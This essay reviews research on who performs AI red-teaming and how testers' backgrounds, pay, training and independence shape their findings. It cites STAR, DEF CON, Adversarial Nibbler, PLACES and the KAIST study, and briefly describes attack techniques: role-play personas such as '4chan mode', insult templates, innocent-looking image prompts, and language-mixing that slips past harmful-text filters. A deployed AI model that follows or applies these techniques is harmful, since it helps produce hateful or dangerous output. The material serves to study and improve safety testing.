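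Annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent they were, so a developer could not solve the inconsistency by avoiding annotators with particular traits.

Unstable ratings weaken some uses of demographic matching more than others. If people's ratings fluctuate at random, a real difference between groups is harder to see, but neither group's average is consistently pushed up, so the fluctuations are an unlikely explanation for the nine-point gap on hate speech in *STAR*. They are a bigger problem when a developer relies on a single matched annotator. If one Black woman marks a dialogue as harmless, the developer has learned what she thought of that wording on that day, which may not be what she would say next week, let alone what most Black women would say.

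Developers could deal with this by using several matched annotators for each disputed output and occasionally showing them the same item again, slightly reworded. They could also check whether people judge content about their own group more consistently. If so, that would be strong evidence that lived experience gives them knowledge outsiders lack. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at annotators' traits in general, but not at whether a prompt was about the annotator's own group.

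### Who attacks

The STAR researchers expected in-group attackers to be more realistic, but did not find them more successful. When told to attack their own group, members got the chatbot to break at least one rule in 41% of dialogues, compared with 35% for outsiders (p = 0.10). Members got it to break the specific rule they had been told to target in 26% of dialogues, compared with 29% for outsiders (p = 0.30).

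Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. But the experiment has too little data to rule out a difference in success between backgrounds as large as the one between annotators on hate speech. The p-values imply that the result for any rule is compatible with anything from a 1-point disadvantage for members to an advantage of about 13 points, and the result for the targeted rule with anything from a 9-point disadvantage to a 3-point advantage.

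Practice could also matter. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes an experiment where people tried to elicit stereotypes about their own group from a chatbot, which caused them some psychological strain. They struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success. A short experiment may therefore measure how quickly people learn to attack a chatbot more than what they know about the stereotypes.

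Of the three claims about selection, these experiments best support the claim that selection changes what people judge harmful. Belonging to a particular group has a modest effect on average, but it can decide whether an individual output is judged harmful. It is still unclear whether selection changes how often attacks succeed, since *STAR* tested this for only one kind of background and its results were inconclusive.

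The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether selection changes what testers attempt, because *STAR* told its attackers which rule to break and which group to target. These instructions made the comparison fair, but they removed most of the choices that a tester's background would normally influence. An outsider who would never have thought of targeting Hispanic women did so because the instructions said to. To find out what testers attempt on their own, researchers would have to let them choose their targets.

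## Comparisons of real exercises with different testers

In most real exercises, testers choose at least some of their own targets, and different groups often test very different subjects. But the groups also work under different instructions and on different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the testers themselves.

### Twenty themes in four collections

*STAR* compared its own dialogues with three other collections: attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, attacks by visitors to DEF CON in August 2023, and chatbot conversations from 2023 that ordinary users had flagged for an undesirable response. The researchers drew up to 4,000 dialogues at random from each. A program mapped the dialogues by similarity and divided them into 20 clusters, which the researchers read and named. The table below converts the paper's counts for nine of the themes into percentages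 of each collection.

| Theme | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON | *STAR* | Flagged real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Creative writing and sexual content | 16.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Online accounts and passwords | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 0.2 | 9.2 | under 0.1 | 2.2 |
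| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7 | 1.2 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| Racism | 2.0 | 2.1 | 16.2 | 1.7 |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.1 |
| Software and image analysis | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 13.5 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for help with malicious acts more than 20 times as often as the DEF CON visitors did. If we scaled the two collections to the same size and paired their dialogues by theme, only about 37% would have a match.

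Nearly half (49%) of the flagged conversations from real use concern advice, software and images, or the chatbot's inability to respond, but those themes together make up about 1% of the dialogues in each of the three red-teaming exercises.

People flag responses for being useless as well as for being dangerous, and a red team told to look for hate speech has no reason to test whether the chatbot writes working code, so we can't conclude that the red teams missed half of the harm. Flagged conversations also leave out some of the worst misuse, because a user who gets good instructions for a crime is unlikely to complain. Flagged conversations are useful for finding subjects that nobody tested, but they are a poor measure of which subjects matter most.

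The comparison does not isolate the effect of the testers either, because the instructions, models and dates also differed. Gender bias, racism and medicine account for 56% of the dialogues in the *STAR* column, mostly because *STAR*'s researchers had told people to attack those subjects. The chatbots' replies also affected the themes, since the program grouped whole dialogues. One theme, which consists largely of refusals and questions about how the AI was trained, makes up 18% of the DEF CON dialogues and 3% of Anthropic's, and some of that difference may come from models that refused more often. Anthropic's workers had also finished before ChatGPT came out and made tricks for fooling chatbots a popular subject online. The researchers who made the comparison acknowledge that it relied on existing datasets and was not controlled.

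### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise behind the Anthropic column. Anthropic hired 324 people in the US, nearly all of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It asked them to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", suggested some topics and otherwise let them decide what to try. They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, some with safety measures and some without.

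Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25, and two were 65 or older. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population figures that Ganguli and colleagues cite.

These figures are a poor guide to who produced the attacks, because about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them, an average of more than 600 each. The survey was anonymous, so Anthropic could not link the answers to the attacks or check whether workers from different backgrounds tried different things. We therefore can't learn from the largest of the early crowdworker exercises whether testers' backgrounds affected what they found. Anthropic could have allowed this analysis by labeling each worker's survey and attacks with the same random code.

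The way Anthropic paid testers also influenced what they tried. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour if they worked faster. Some reused a template that asked for a word that began with a certain letter and insulted a certain group. They could produce many attacks with hardly any thought by changing the letter and the group. People from quite different backgrounds might well have done the same if paid this way, and the same workers might have been more inventive if Anthropic had paid them by the hour.

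When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by subject, the most common labels were:

- discrimination and injustice;
- hate speech and offensive language;
- violence and incitement;
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating;
- bullying and harassment.

Attacks that sought unethical but non-violent behaviour succeeded relatively often, possibly because they were subtler than the others. Discrimination and hate speech were more common subjects, however, which suggests that the workers didn't simply choose the easiest attacks. Many probably tried whatever came to mind first when asked to make an AI offensive.

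Ganguli and colleagues also report seeing no attacks that asked for malicious programs, even though the models had been trained partly on computer code. They thought domain experts might have tried such attacks, but also that Anthropic could have mentioned code in the instructions. Because either change could have helped, the missing attacks aren't clear evidence that the company chose the wrong people.

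A smaller group, Anthropic's own staff, tested the same models informally and found successful kinds of attack that do not appear among the larger group's 38,961 attacks. In one, they asked a model to play a malevolent character, such as someone in "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for abusive posts, and the model complied.

This is only an anecdote, because Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many staff took part or how long they spent. The staff also worked on these models for a living and, unlike the crowdworkers, didn't have to finish five conversations to get paid. They found the role-play attack on the models with the most safety training, and only about 20% of the crowdworkers' attacks were on those models. Still, the episode shows that one group can make thousands of attempts without trying a simple idea that occurs to another.

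### DEF CON

At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, members of the public attacked eight models from different developers over three days. According to the organisers' *Generative AI Red Teaming Transparency Report* (Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 2,244 people took part and had more than 17,000 conversations. Most were conference attendees, but the organisers also brought in students from community colleges.

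Each DEF CON participant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 challenges. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to make it get a sum wrong. The list probably explains much of the DEF CON column, where a quarter of the dialogues concern passwords or personal data and 9% concern mathematics. The *STAR* paper describes the release of personal information as not a key intended target, yet at least one challenge directly targeted something close to it.

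Hackers might have gone after passwords even without the challenge, but nurses given the same list might have done so too. The organisers could have learned more about the effect of participants' backgrounds by recording their occupations. Everyone had the same list and the same amount of time, so if security professionals had chosen the credit card challenge much more often than students did, their backgrounds would have been a plausible reason.

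### An open contest for image generators

Two exercises with image generators allow a fairer comparison because they used nearly the same interface. The earlier one, *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), was an open online contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. For instance, a request for a horse sleeping in ketchup may produce what looks like a dead horse in blood.

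For each prompt, participants saw up to 12 images from several models. They could submit any image they considered harmful, then describe the attack, the harm and the group affected. The organisers advertised on social media and on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and held six hackathons at colleges including Harvard. They offered places on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at an academic workshop, which would appeal mainly to students and researchers. Based on visits to the website, they estimated that 57.5% of participants were from North America, about 21% from Asia and a negligible number from Africa.

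The contest was open to anyone, but only 88 people submitted anything in the first round, and one of them made about 37% of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues sensibly reduced this person's weight in their analysis by using random samples of the submissions, but no such correction can show what other participants would have tried if more of them had been active.

Five professional raters then checked each submission, and they rejected most reports of stereotypes or bias. Participants applied that label to 407 submissions, at least one rater applied it to 150, and a majority of raters applied it to only three. By contrast, participants applied the label for sexually explicit images 821 times, and a majority of raters applied it 769 times.

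Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and lived experience affect what they see as a stereotype. They also think their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. That is plausible, but the raters also saw less of the evidence. For example, if a participant asks for pictures of a nurse, gets 12 women and reports a stereotype, a rater who sees only one of those pictures has little reason to object. The organisers could test whether this matters by showing raters all 12 images.

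A developer who kept only the reports that a majority of raters confirmed would have recorded three stereotypes in this contest instead of 407. Adding testers who look for stereotypes would barely change that total if the same raters continued to reject their reports.

### Four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, used the contest's interface with people the contest had barely reached. They worked with universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), Mangalore (Karnataka, India) and Phagwara (Punjab, India). They avoided capitals and the largest cities because they wanted people whose lives are poorly represented in AI safety research. Students did the testing, and faculty supervised them.

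The resulting dataset, PLACES, is much larger than the version of the contest data with which Rastogi and colleagues compare it.

| | Adversarial Nibbler | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 104 | 524 |
| Prompt-image pairs | 3,025 | 26,139 |
| Different prompts | 2,396 | about 20,500 |
| Recruitment | Open online contest | Four partner universities |
| Rewards | Leaderboard, chance to publish | Mainly pay, with local variations |

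The figure of 524 may be too low because more than half of the records from Karnataka lack an identifier for the person who made them.

Only 83 prompts appear in both datasets. A language-identification program found 25 to 55 languages at each of the four sites and 21 in the contest. Some of that difference comes from size, since each site produced at least twice as many prompts as the whole contest, and larger collections tend to include more rare languages.

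The contest scored higher than PLACES on two measures of variety. In the contest, 42% of prompts switched languages within a sentence, against 20% in PLACES, and 74% contained at least one culturally specific term, against 58%. This seems odd because the contest's participants were mostly Western. However, its cultural references were mainly to art, and the words most closely associated with its sexually explicit images include the names of illustrators such as Alphonse Mucha and Boris Vallejo. A few people who kept adding artists' names to their prompts could have raised the cultural share, and perhaps the language share too, if the program mistook foreign names for foreign words. Cultural references in PLACES covered more subjects, including food, places, rituals, social life and law. A simple count of cultural terms can therefore be a misleading measure of coverage.

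The most interesting results are the failures that only someone with local knowledge would be likely to notice. Participants objected to images of:

- people entering an Indian temple in sandals;
- peacocks kept as pets in India, which the law forbids;
- a monitor lizard inside an Indian house, which some people consider a very bad omen;
- fishermen from Ghana's Ga people at work on a Tuesday, which is taboo;
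- an African man waving with his left hand.

Other failures were simple mistakes about local things. When a participant in Ghana asked for a lawyer asleep in a "Boneshaker", a well-known local type of vehicle, the model drew a bed. When asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people, it drew a white man operating on a sheep. Anyone can see that the second picture is wrong, but finding the error requires a tester who thinks to ask for an Ewe surgeon.

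Contest participants had already reported some of these kinds of failure, including pictures that broke religious food rules and poor depictions of African and Asian landmarks. To list the new harms, Rastogi and colleagues grouped comments on about 15% of the submissions with the help of a language model. They left out Nigeria because its participants wrote very few comments. PLACES added many examples to known categories and some that fit no known category, such as omens, but nobody searched the contest data for omens in the same way.

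The dataset also gives some evidence on whether local knowledge helps attacks succeed. Rastogi and colleagues translated prompts that mix English with another language fully into English, then ran both versions through two programs that detect harmful text. One program, ShieldGemma, flagged a request involving raw pork in a "mosque" but not the same request with "masjid". It missed the mixed-language versions of about 39% of the prompts it flagged in English.

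This makes mixing languages look like a powerful attack, but the reverse also happened. The table gives the percentage of all prompts whose verdict changed.

| Program | Flagged only in English | Flagged only in the mixed version |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Perspective API | 5.3 | 5.0 |

For Perspective API, the two effects almost cancel out, so mixing languages changes the verdict on particular prompts but doesn't help attackers much on average. A bilingual attacker who can try both versions still has an advantage, because she can use whichever one passes the filter. These tests covered only text filters, so they don't show whether mixed prompts were better at producing harmful images.

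The seriousness of the reported harms is also hard to judge. PLACES counts a badly drawn festival and a picture that encourages hatred of an ethnic group as one submission each. Faculty supervisors checked the students' work, but no independent panel rated it, as one did in the contest. An automated image filter classified 55.5% of the images as safe, including 85% of those that participants had labelled sexually explicit. The students may have had stricter standards than the filter's designers, the filter may have missed real problems, or some labels may have been wrong. Rastogi and colleagues could find out by asking a second group of people from each region, and another group from elsewhere, to judge the same images.

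### How much came from the training?

The PLACES organisers also trained and guided the people they recruited. Before the testing, they ran workshops on AI safety and held events where participants practised writing prompts based on local metaphors and symbols. During the 12 weeks of testing, they met supervisors every week and encouraged participants to use their own experience, surroundings and everyday language. Every month they sent examples of good prompts, such as a request for a picture of a particular market in Kano. They also sent examples of repetitive prompts, which they discouraged, such as those with common phrases for fake blood ("red paint") or short descriptions ("Indian man").

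This affects the comparison with the contest, where fake blood was a popular trick. If organisers ask a group for local detail and tell it to stop writing about red paint, its prompts will reflect those instructions, whoever is in the group. The models also differed in part, because both exercises used versions of Stable Diffusion but the first round of the contest added DALL-E 2, and PLACES added Google's Imagen and Muse. The students were paid, which probably made them persist for longer than contestants hoping for a place on a leaderboard.

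But the training can't account for everything, because a workshop can encourage people to think about taboos without teaching them which day Ga fishermen stay ashore. The organisers' advice probably explains much of why participants looked for local harms, but much of what they recognised depended on their backgrounds. In the model of a panel's chances of finding a flaw, the training would raise the chances much more for people who already have the knowledge than for anyone else.

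Comparing the four sites with one another is more useful than comparing them with the contest, because all four had the same interface and broadly the same training. Participants targeted religion more often at the Indian sites and ethnicity more often at the African ones, and Nigerian participants reported more hate and harassment than the others. On the map of prompts, some clusters came almost entirely from one region. These differences are the best evidence so far that people from different places try different things when given similar instructions and a free choice of target.

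Even this comparison has weaknesses. The organisers told everyone to draw on local life, so we would expect students in Kano and Mangalore to write different prompts. The universities also recruited and paid people differently, and their supervisors may have encouraged different things. All the participants were university students, so they were younger and better educated than most of their neighbours, and an older fisherman might have reported taboos that none of them knew.

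A better test would give the same workshops, pay and models to students in, say, Ohio and Kano, and ask both groups to look for harms affecting people in Kano. The Ohio students could use the internet, as any ordinary red team could. If they found most of the same problems, a developer could write better instructions instead of recruiting in Kano. If they didn't, the remaining gap would directly measure what local testers add.

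### Singapore and the clinicians

Singapore's government agency for infocomm and media, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, held a red-teaming challenge in late 2024 that also relied on local knowledge. It ran the event with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped to organise the DEF CON event. People from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models, using both English and regional languages. The organisers found bias in both English and the regional languages (evaluation report, 2025).

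The challenge compared languages but had no comparison group of outsiders looking for the same biases. It therefore shows that people from the region can find regional problems, but not how many of them a panel from California would have missed. Comparing languages also doesn't isolate the effect of the testers, because an attack that works in Thai but not in English may work only because the model's safeguards are weaker in Thai. A developer might find many such failures by translating its existing tests.

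*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event where 80 people tested OpenAI's models with realistic clinical cases. They worked in teams of clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. Medically trained reviewers judged about 20% of the answers inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate, biased or bad for privacy.

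Chang and colleagues ran the same 376 prompts on several versions of ChatGPT, so they could compare the models fairly. They could not do the same for the testers, because there was no separate team without clinicians. Medical training probably affected the cases people wrote, and it is even more likely to have helped them judge the answers, but we can't tell from mixed teams which mattered more. The organisers could have found out by having clinicians and engineers write prompts separately, then asking the same doctors to judge all the answers without knowing who had written each prompt.

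## What testers report, and the terms they work under

The prompts from a red-teaming exercise show what testers tried, but not what a manager told them not to test or what the company did with their findings. To learn that, researchers have to choose testers to talk to.

### Whom the interviewers reached

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems or do closely related work. They advertised on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first participants to introduce others. Introductions are a practical way to find people in a small profession, but people tend to introduce friends and colleagues, so a few workplaces can strongly influence the results. Only two of the 17 were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

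Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, recruited people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. These are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful outputs, which researchers can run against multiple models. They searched public platforms for such datasets, identified 107 suitable people and ranked them by downloads, citations and similar signs of popularity. They invited the top 76, and 22 accepted. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

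This was a sensible way to find people with influential datasets, but it left out anyone whose work is secret. Only 3 of the 16 invitees from industry agreed to take part, compared with 19 of the other 60. The numbers are too small to show why, though confidentiality is an obvious possibility.

We can't estimate from either sample what share of all red teamers have a given experience. Interviews are better for showing that something happens and how it happens.

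### Who decides what counts as a risk

Some of the testers in China worked from lists of words. One worked for a social media platform where an AI system writes comments under users' posts. His team of four divided a list of keywords among themselves, and their discussions stayed within the list. Another, an expert in crisis management, tested a government chatbot. He received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see if the chatbot would repeat them. His expertise could affect how he worded a prompt but had little effect on which risks he looked for.

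The people who build datasets have more freedom, although those who reuse someone else's prompts usually take over that person's definition of harm as well. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe several personal judgements that went into the datasets:

- One participant chose mostly prompts about illegal activity, because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious.
- Another was building a dataset about stigma. His team kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US.
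- A third removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them.
- A fourth was working abroad and couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed from that of his home country.

Each decision is defensible, but it affects every model later tested with the dataset. A developer could recruit a diverse panel and still rely on one graduate student's view of which stigmas are reasonable.

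Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also argue that testers' academic training shapes how they understand the task. Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search for as many successful attacks as possible. The other two saw it as detecting offensive or contradictory text, a familiar problem in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. But at least five participants named that field as their own, and only two of them saw the task this way. Training may matter, but in this sample it did not reliably predict how a person approached the work.

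None of the 22 testers in the sample had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, even though one said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional. Nineteen tested only single messages, so they would miss harms that develop over a long conversation.

### Whose findings lead to changes

Findings can be harder to act on when testing starts late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw can mean expensive changes and a delay.

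One tester recalled that, on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another had tested weather-prediction software. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports his team produced and considered using them to promote the product on social media. When the team then found that it could break into the system and pause the sensors connected to the AI, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

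Junior testers may be easier to ignore. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another the whole red team was four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues conclude that junior testers often meet more resistance. That is believable, but they had no records of how many reported flaws each company fixed. A developer could check by recording who reported each flaw and whether it was fixed. If the company mostly fixes flaws that senior people report, a student added to the panel because she speaks Swahili may find serious flaws that are never fixed.

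Managers may also choose people for their willingness to put up with a task. One woman said that men on her team had complained that reviewing AI-generated pornography was affecting their private lives. She said managers gradually replaced them with women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, but it describes a selection criterion that is unrelated to skill at recognising harmful pornography and would never appear in a public document.

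These interviews contain little about testers with no technical training. An engineer working on an AI therapy product told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had helped test it, and that their standard questionnaires, which worked well in clinics, confused or annoyed people when a chatbot asked the questions. This suggests that expertise may not carry over to a new setting, although the psychologists might have described what happened differently.

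### Twenty testers from stigmatised universities

A better account of non-technical testers comes from South Korea, where *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for a university outside the Seoul area. Employers, acquaintances and even potential spouses often look down on people who attended these universities. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, by a team mainly from KAIST, a science and technology university, describes how 20 such students and graduates tried to make chatbots express this prejudice.

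The researchers advertised in two online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and warned that the work might involve offensive content. The 117 people who volunteered described bad experiences they had had because of the stereotype and filled in a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. The researchers excluded seven people who reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness, and gave them information about counselling. They then chose 20 of the remaining 110, but the paper doesn't explain how. Fourteen of the 20 were women and nine were undergraduates. The participants were 19 to 38 years old.

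Each participant had a 20-minute introduction to red teaming and then 45 minutes to attack a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. The researchers provided optional templates, such as one that asks the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, but used unrelated subjects in the examples so that participants would supply their own material.

One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then insults him on the phone to a friend. Without being asked, the chatbot added that the tutor looked shabby and spoke without confidence. Another participant found a framework that worked and reused it with different characters, including a senior manager about to meet a new employee and a friend giving advice about a blind date.

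Participants also used their own discomfort as a guide. They remembered how an insult had made them feel, tried to get a reply that would produce the same feeling, and asked follow-up questions when they felt uneasy. Lived experience could plausibly help an attacker in this way, because someone who has never had that feeling can't use it to choose the next question.

Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The 63% success rate is hard to compare with other exercises because participants graded their own attempts. Some counted a reply as harmful if it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it, a reply that another annotator might have accepted as accurate.

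### What the work did to them

The researchers measured participants' feelings before and after the 45 minutes. Each effect size in the table is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person (its standard deviation). The last two effect sizes were calculated from the published test results.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
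| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The increases in distress and negative emotions are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in participants' esteem for their own group is much less certain, because its p-value is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05 and the researchers ran several tests. They describe personal self-esteem as stable, but a study of 20 people would usually miss a small fall.

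Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the chatbot's insults must be true. One said it felt as if the whole world were speaking to her, because the chatbot had learned from what everyone had written. Nobody reported lasting distress, though the researchers did not follow participants over the long term. Still, 14 participants thought 45 minutes was too short, and most said they would like to take part again.

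The study had no control group of outsiders, such as graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul, attacking the same chatbots. We therefore can't tell how much of the distress came from seeing insults about one's own group and how much from spending 45 minutes on a difficult and unpleasant task. We also don't know whether the participants' experience of the stereotype made their attacks any better. They believed it did, and one said that people who hadn't experienced it "can't ask deeper questions". The *STAR* experiment, which did include outsiders, found no clear difference in how often the two groups' attacks succeeded, but those attacks concerned race and gender.

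A follow-up study could give graduates of prestigious universities the same templates and 45 minutes. Both groups would then judge a mixture of all the conversations without knowing who wrote each one. That would separate any skill in attacking from a tendency to see more harm.

### Protecting testers also changes the panel

The KAIST researchers excluded seven volunteers, 6% of the total, because of trauma symptoms. This was a reasonable precaution, since the study was going to expose people to insults about themselves, but it also affected who took part. If discrimination had caused the symptoms, the study lost some of the people who knew most about discrimination's worst effects. The loss was probably smaller if the cause was something else, such as a car accident. The paper does not report the cause, and nobody knows how many others decided not to apply after reading the warning about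 offensive content.

Screening for resilience could have a larger effect. In this study, participants who were more satisfied with their university tended to show smaller increases in distress (a correlation of −0.45). A developer that wanted testers who could cope with the work might therefore choose the people the stereotype had bothered least. Those testers might give lower severity ratings, and readers of the report couldn't tell that screening was the cause.

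A lack of protection also affects who remains a tester, because people who can't stand the work leave. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. Zhang and colleagues point to research showing that repeated exposure to harmful content has harmed the mental health of crowdworkers and content moderators, so people who test for months may face greater risks than those in the 45-minute study.

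Developers can protect testers and still use some of their knowledge. Someone with trauma symptoms might help to write the list of risks, or suggest situations for other people to turn into prompts, without reading any of the chatbot's replies. The KAIST researchers paid participants in full even if they stopped early, and a counselling psychologist watched for signs of distress. The researchers also recommend counting a good reply as an achievement, because participants whose only goal was to elicit insults could succeed only by getting replies that hurt them.

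### Hours, pay and confidentiality

Someone who passes every screening test may still be unable to accept the terms. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the people who tested GPT-4. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on it over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total. The KAIST participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour, for work that drew on painful personal experience.

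The testers Murgia met matched OpenAI's own description of its panel as highly educated and largely Western. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. He said the model had at times talked to him like a white person and given prejudiced answers about particular groups.

A professor with flexible hours can probably find 40 hours over several months more easily than a nurse who works shifts. At $100 an hour, time was probably a bigger obstacle than pay for most people. These figures are historical and may not be current. The five-hour annual minimum for OpenAI's later Red Teaming Network would suit far more people.

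Secrecy can be as necessary for a chemical finding as for an unfixed software flaw. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and, with the help of additional tools, found a place to make it. White and the others spoke to a newspaper about a month after the model came out, so any promise of confidentiality evidently did not keep everyone silent permanently.

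Confidentiality agreements deter some people more than others. Security consultants routinely sign them, but a campaigner who can't talk about what she finds may see no point in taking part. Academics need to publish. If a developer can review their papers first, the power to remove only dangerous details would put off few people, but the power to block criticism would discourage those most likely to criticise. A developer could find out whether its terms have this effect by recording who turns down an invitation and asking why.

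Early access attracts a different group, AI researchers, who may accept modest pay to study a model months before their rivals. A nurse or shopkeeper gains nothing from seeing it early. Early access also gives researchers a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, so that it invites them again.

An invitation may also protect testers from losing access. One participant told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had flagged the red-teaming work of the participant's laboratory as a breach of its terms and banned the laboratory from using its models through code. OpenAI may have had no way to tell the researchers from real attackers. But if uninvited testers risk a ban for doing what invited testers are free to do, the developer has some control even over research it does not pay for.

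### Does being outside make testers independent?

The case for outside testers is that a developer's employees depend on the company for their salaries, bonuses and friendships, so they may go easy on its models without meaning to. Outsiders have less to lose by delaying a release, and they may think of different attacks. One participant in the study by Ren and colleagues said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws in the training, and so try attacks that those colleagues have already prepared for.

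Critics reply that an outsider whom the developer chooses and pays is not very independent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several ways in which an assessor's judgement could suffer:

- It may be a small organisation that relies on AI companies for money, perhaps on regular contracts from just one of them.
- Its staff may have come from an AI company and still own shares in it.
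- They may hope to work for the company later.

Their main example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. The firm overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Koivula and Tlaie also say research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias results in management's favour. These are reasons to expect a similar problem in AI testing, but they don't show how large it is.

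The interviews from China provide some direct evidence, though from only two testers, that working for an outside firm doesn't always remove the pressure. The tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win and the one who had to stop attacking the weather software both worked for outsourcing firms. A boss who needs the client's next contract may put as much pressure on testers as one who needs the product to ship.

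Being paid didn't stop several of the GPT-4 testers from criticising the model publicly either. Dan Hendrycks, for example, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California, called for "much more robust safety evaluations" before developers gave AI access to the internet. Many of the others praised OpenAI's testing as rigorous. However, people who agree to speak to a journalist may be more outspoken than those who don't.

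A rule about money would not solve the less visible problem of selection. A developer that never punishes a critical report can still invite people it expects to be reasonable by its own standards. Even if each of them is honest, the panel will be more sympathetic to the developer than one chosen by someone else.

Koivula and Tlaie prefer the model of TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The industry still chose and paid its inspectors, but collectively, so no single owner could easily dismiss them. An association that insures boilers also has a strong reason to find faults, since it has to pay when a boiler explodes. An AI evaluator working for a fee has no comparable stake in finding flaws.

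### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House. In it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

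Embedding evaluators in AI companies could give them more time with a model and let them see how staff respond to bad results. Apollo Research had only three days to test one of OpenAI's models, whereas an embedded evaluator could follow a model for months. But she would spend those months among people whose work she has to criticise, and might come to share their assumptions about which risks matter.

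CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they will get or whom they will report to. In October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks, which suggests that it is choosing its own assessors. The pledges that CNBC and NPR describe do not give that choice to a regulator or any other outside body.

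The companies also have few candidates to choose from. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, and names METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. These groups have mainly assessed what models can do and reported when models behave badly. A team from one of them could be entirely independent of the developer and still not test broadly. It might never test the chatbot in Swahili, for example.

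Employees' freedom to talk to evaluators will also matter. CNBC reports that OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and the published statements don't show who is right. Whatever the company intended, an embedded evaluator will learn less if staff believe that talking to one could get them fired.

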